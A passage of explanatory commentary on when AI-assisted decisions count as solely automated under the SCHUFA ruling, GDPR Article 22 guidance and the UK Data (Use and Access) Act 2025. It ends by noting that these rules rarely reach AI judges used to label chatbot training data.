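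Such decisions are unlawful, whether or not anyone complains, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The safeguards include the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the result.

The court considered how much the score influences decisions in practice, which is also a useful question to ask about a hybrid pipeline. If a lender's AI settles 90% of applications and passes the doubtful 10% to loan officers, the officers' work does not make the other 90% human decisions. Even for the 10%, the score may already have determined the outcome if the officers refuse nearly everyone with a low score. However, the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, and it is debatable how closely decisions must follow a score for the score to be decisive. Verfassungsblog (2023)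 notes that the court took its description of the lenders' behaviour from the German court, and that it was less obvious that a score could count as a decision.

A high rate of agreement between officers and the score is also ambiguous. Officers might agree because they never look beyond the score, or because they examine each file carefully and the score is usually right. A lender could find out which by having officers judge a random set of applications before they see the score.

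European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant information. Under these guidelines, routinely approving the computer's result does not count as meaningful human involvement.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. When assessing this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act also gives organisations more freedom than the EU does to automate important decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive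 data, such as health records. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

Both systems protect the person affected by a decision and rely heavily on that person to object. This produces the same bias as appeals on social media. An applicant wrongly refused a loan has a reason to ask for a human review, but one wrongly granted a loan they cannot repay will probably not ask until it is too late.

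The rules also rarely apply to the labels used to train a chatbot. An AI judge that rates one answer about painkillers above another has not made a decision about any person, even if the rating later affects the advice millions of people receive. A developer can therefore use AI judges to decide almost every comparison without these laws requiring it to show that people were meaningfully involved.
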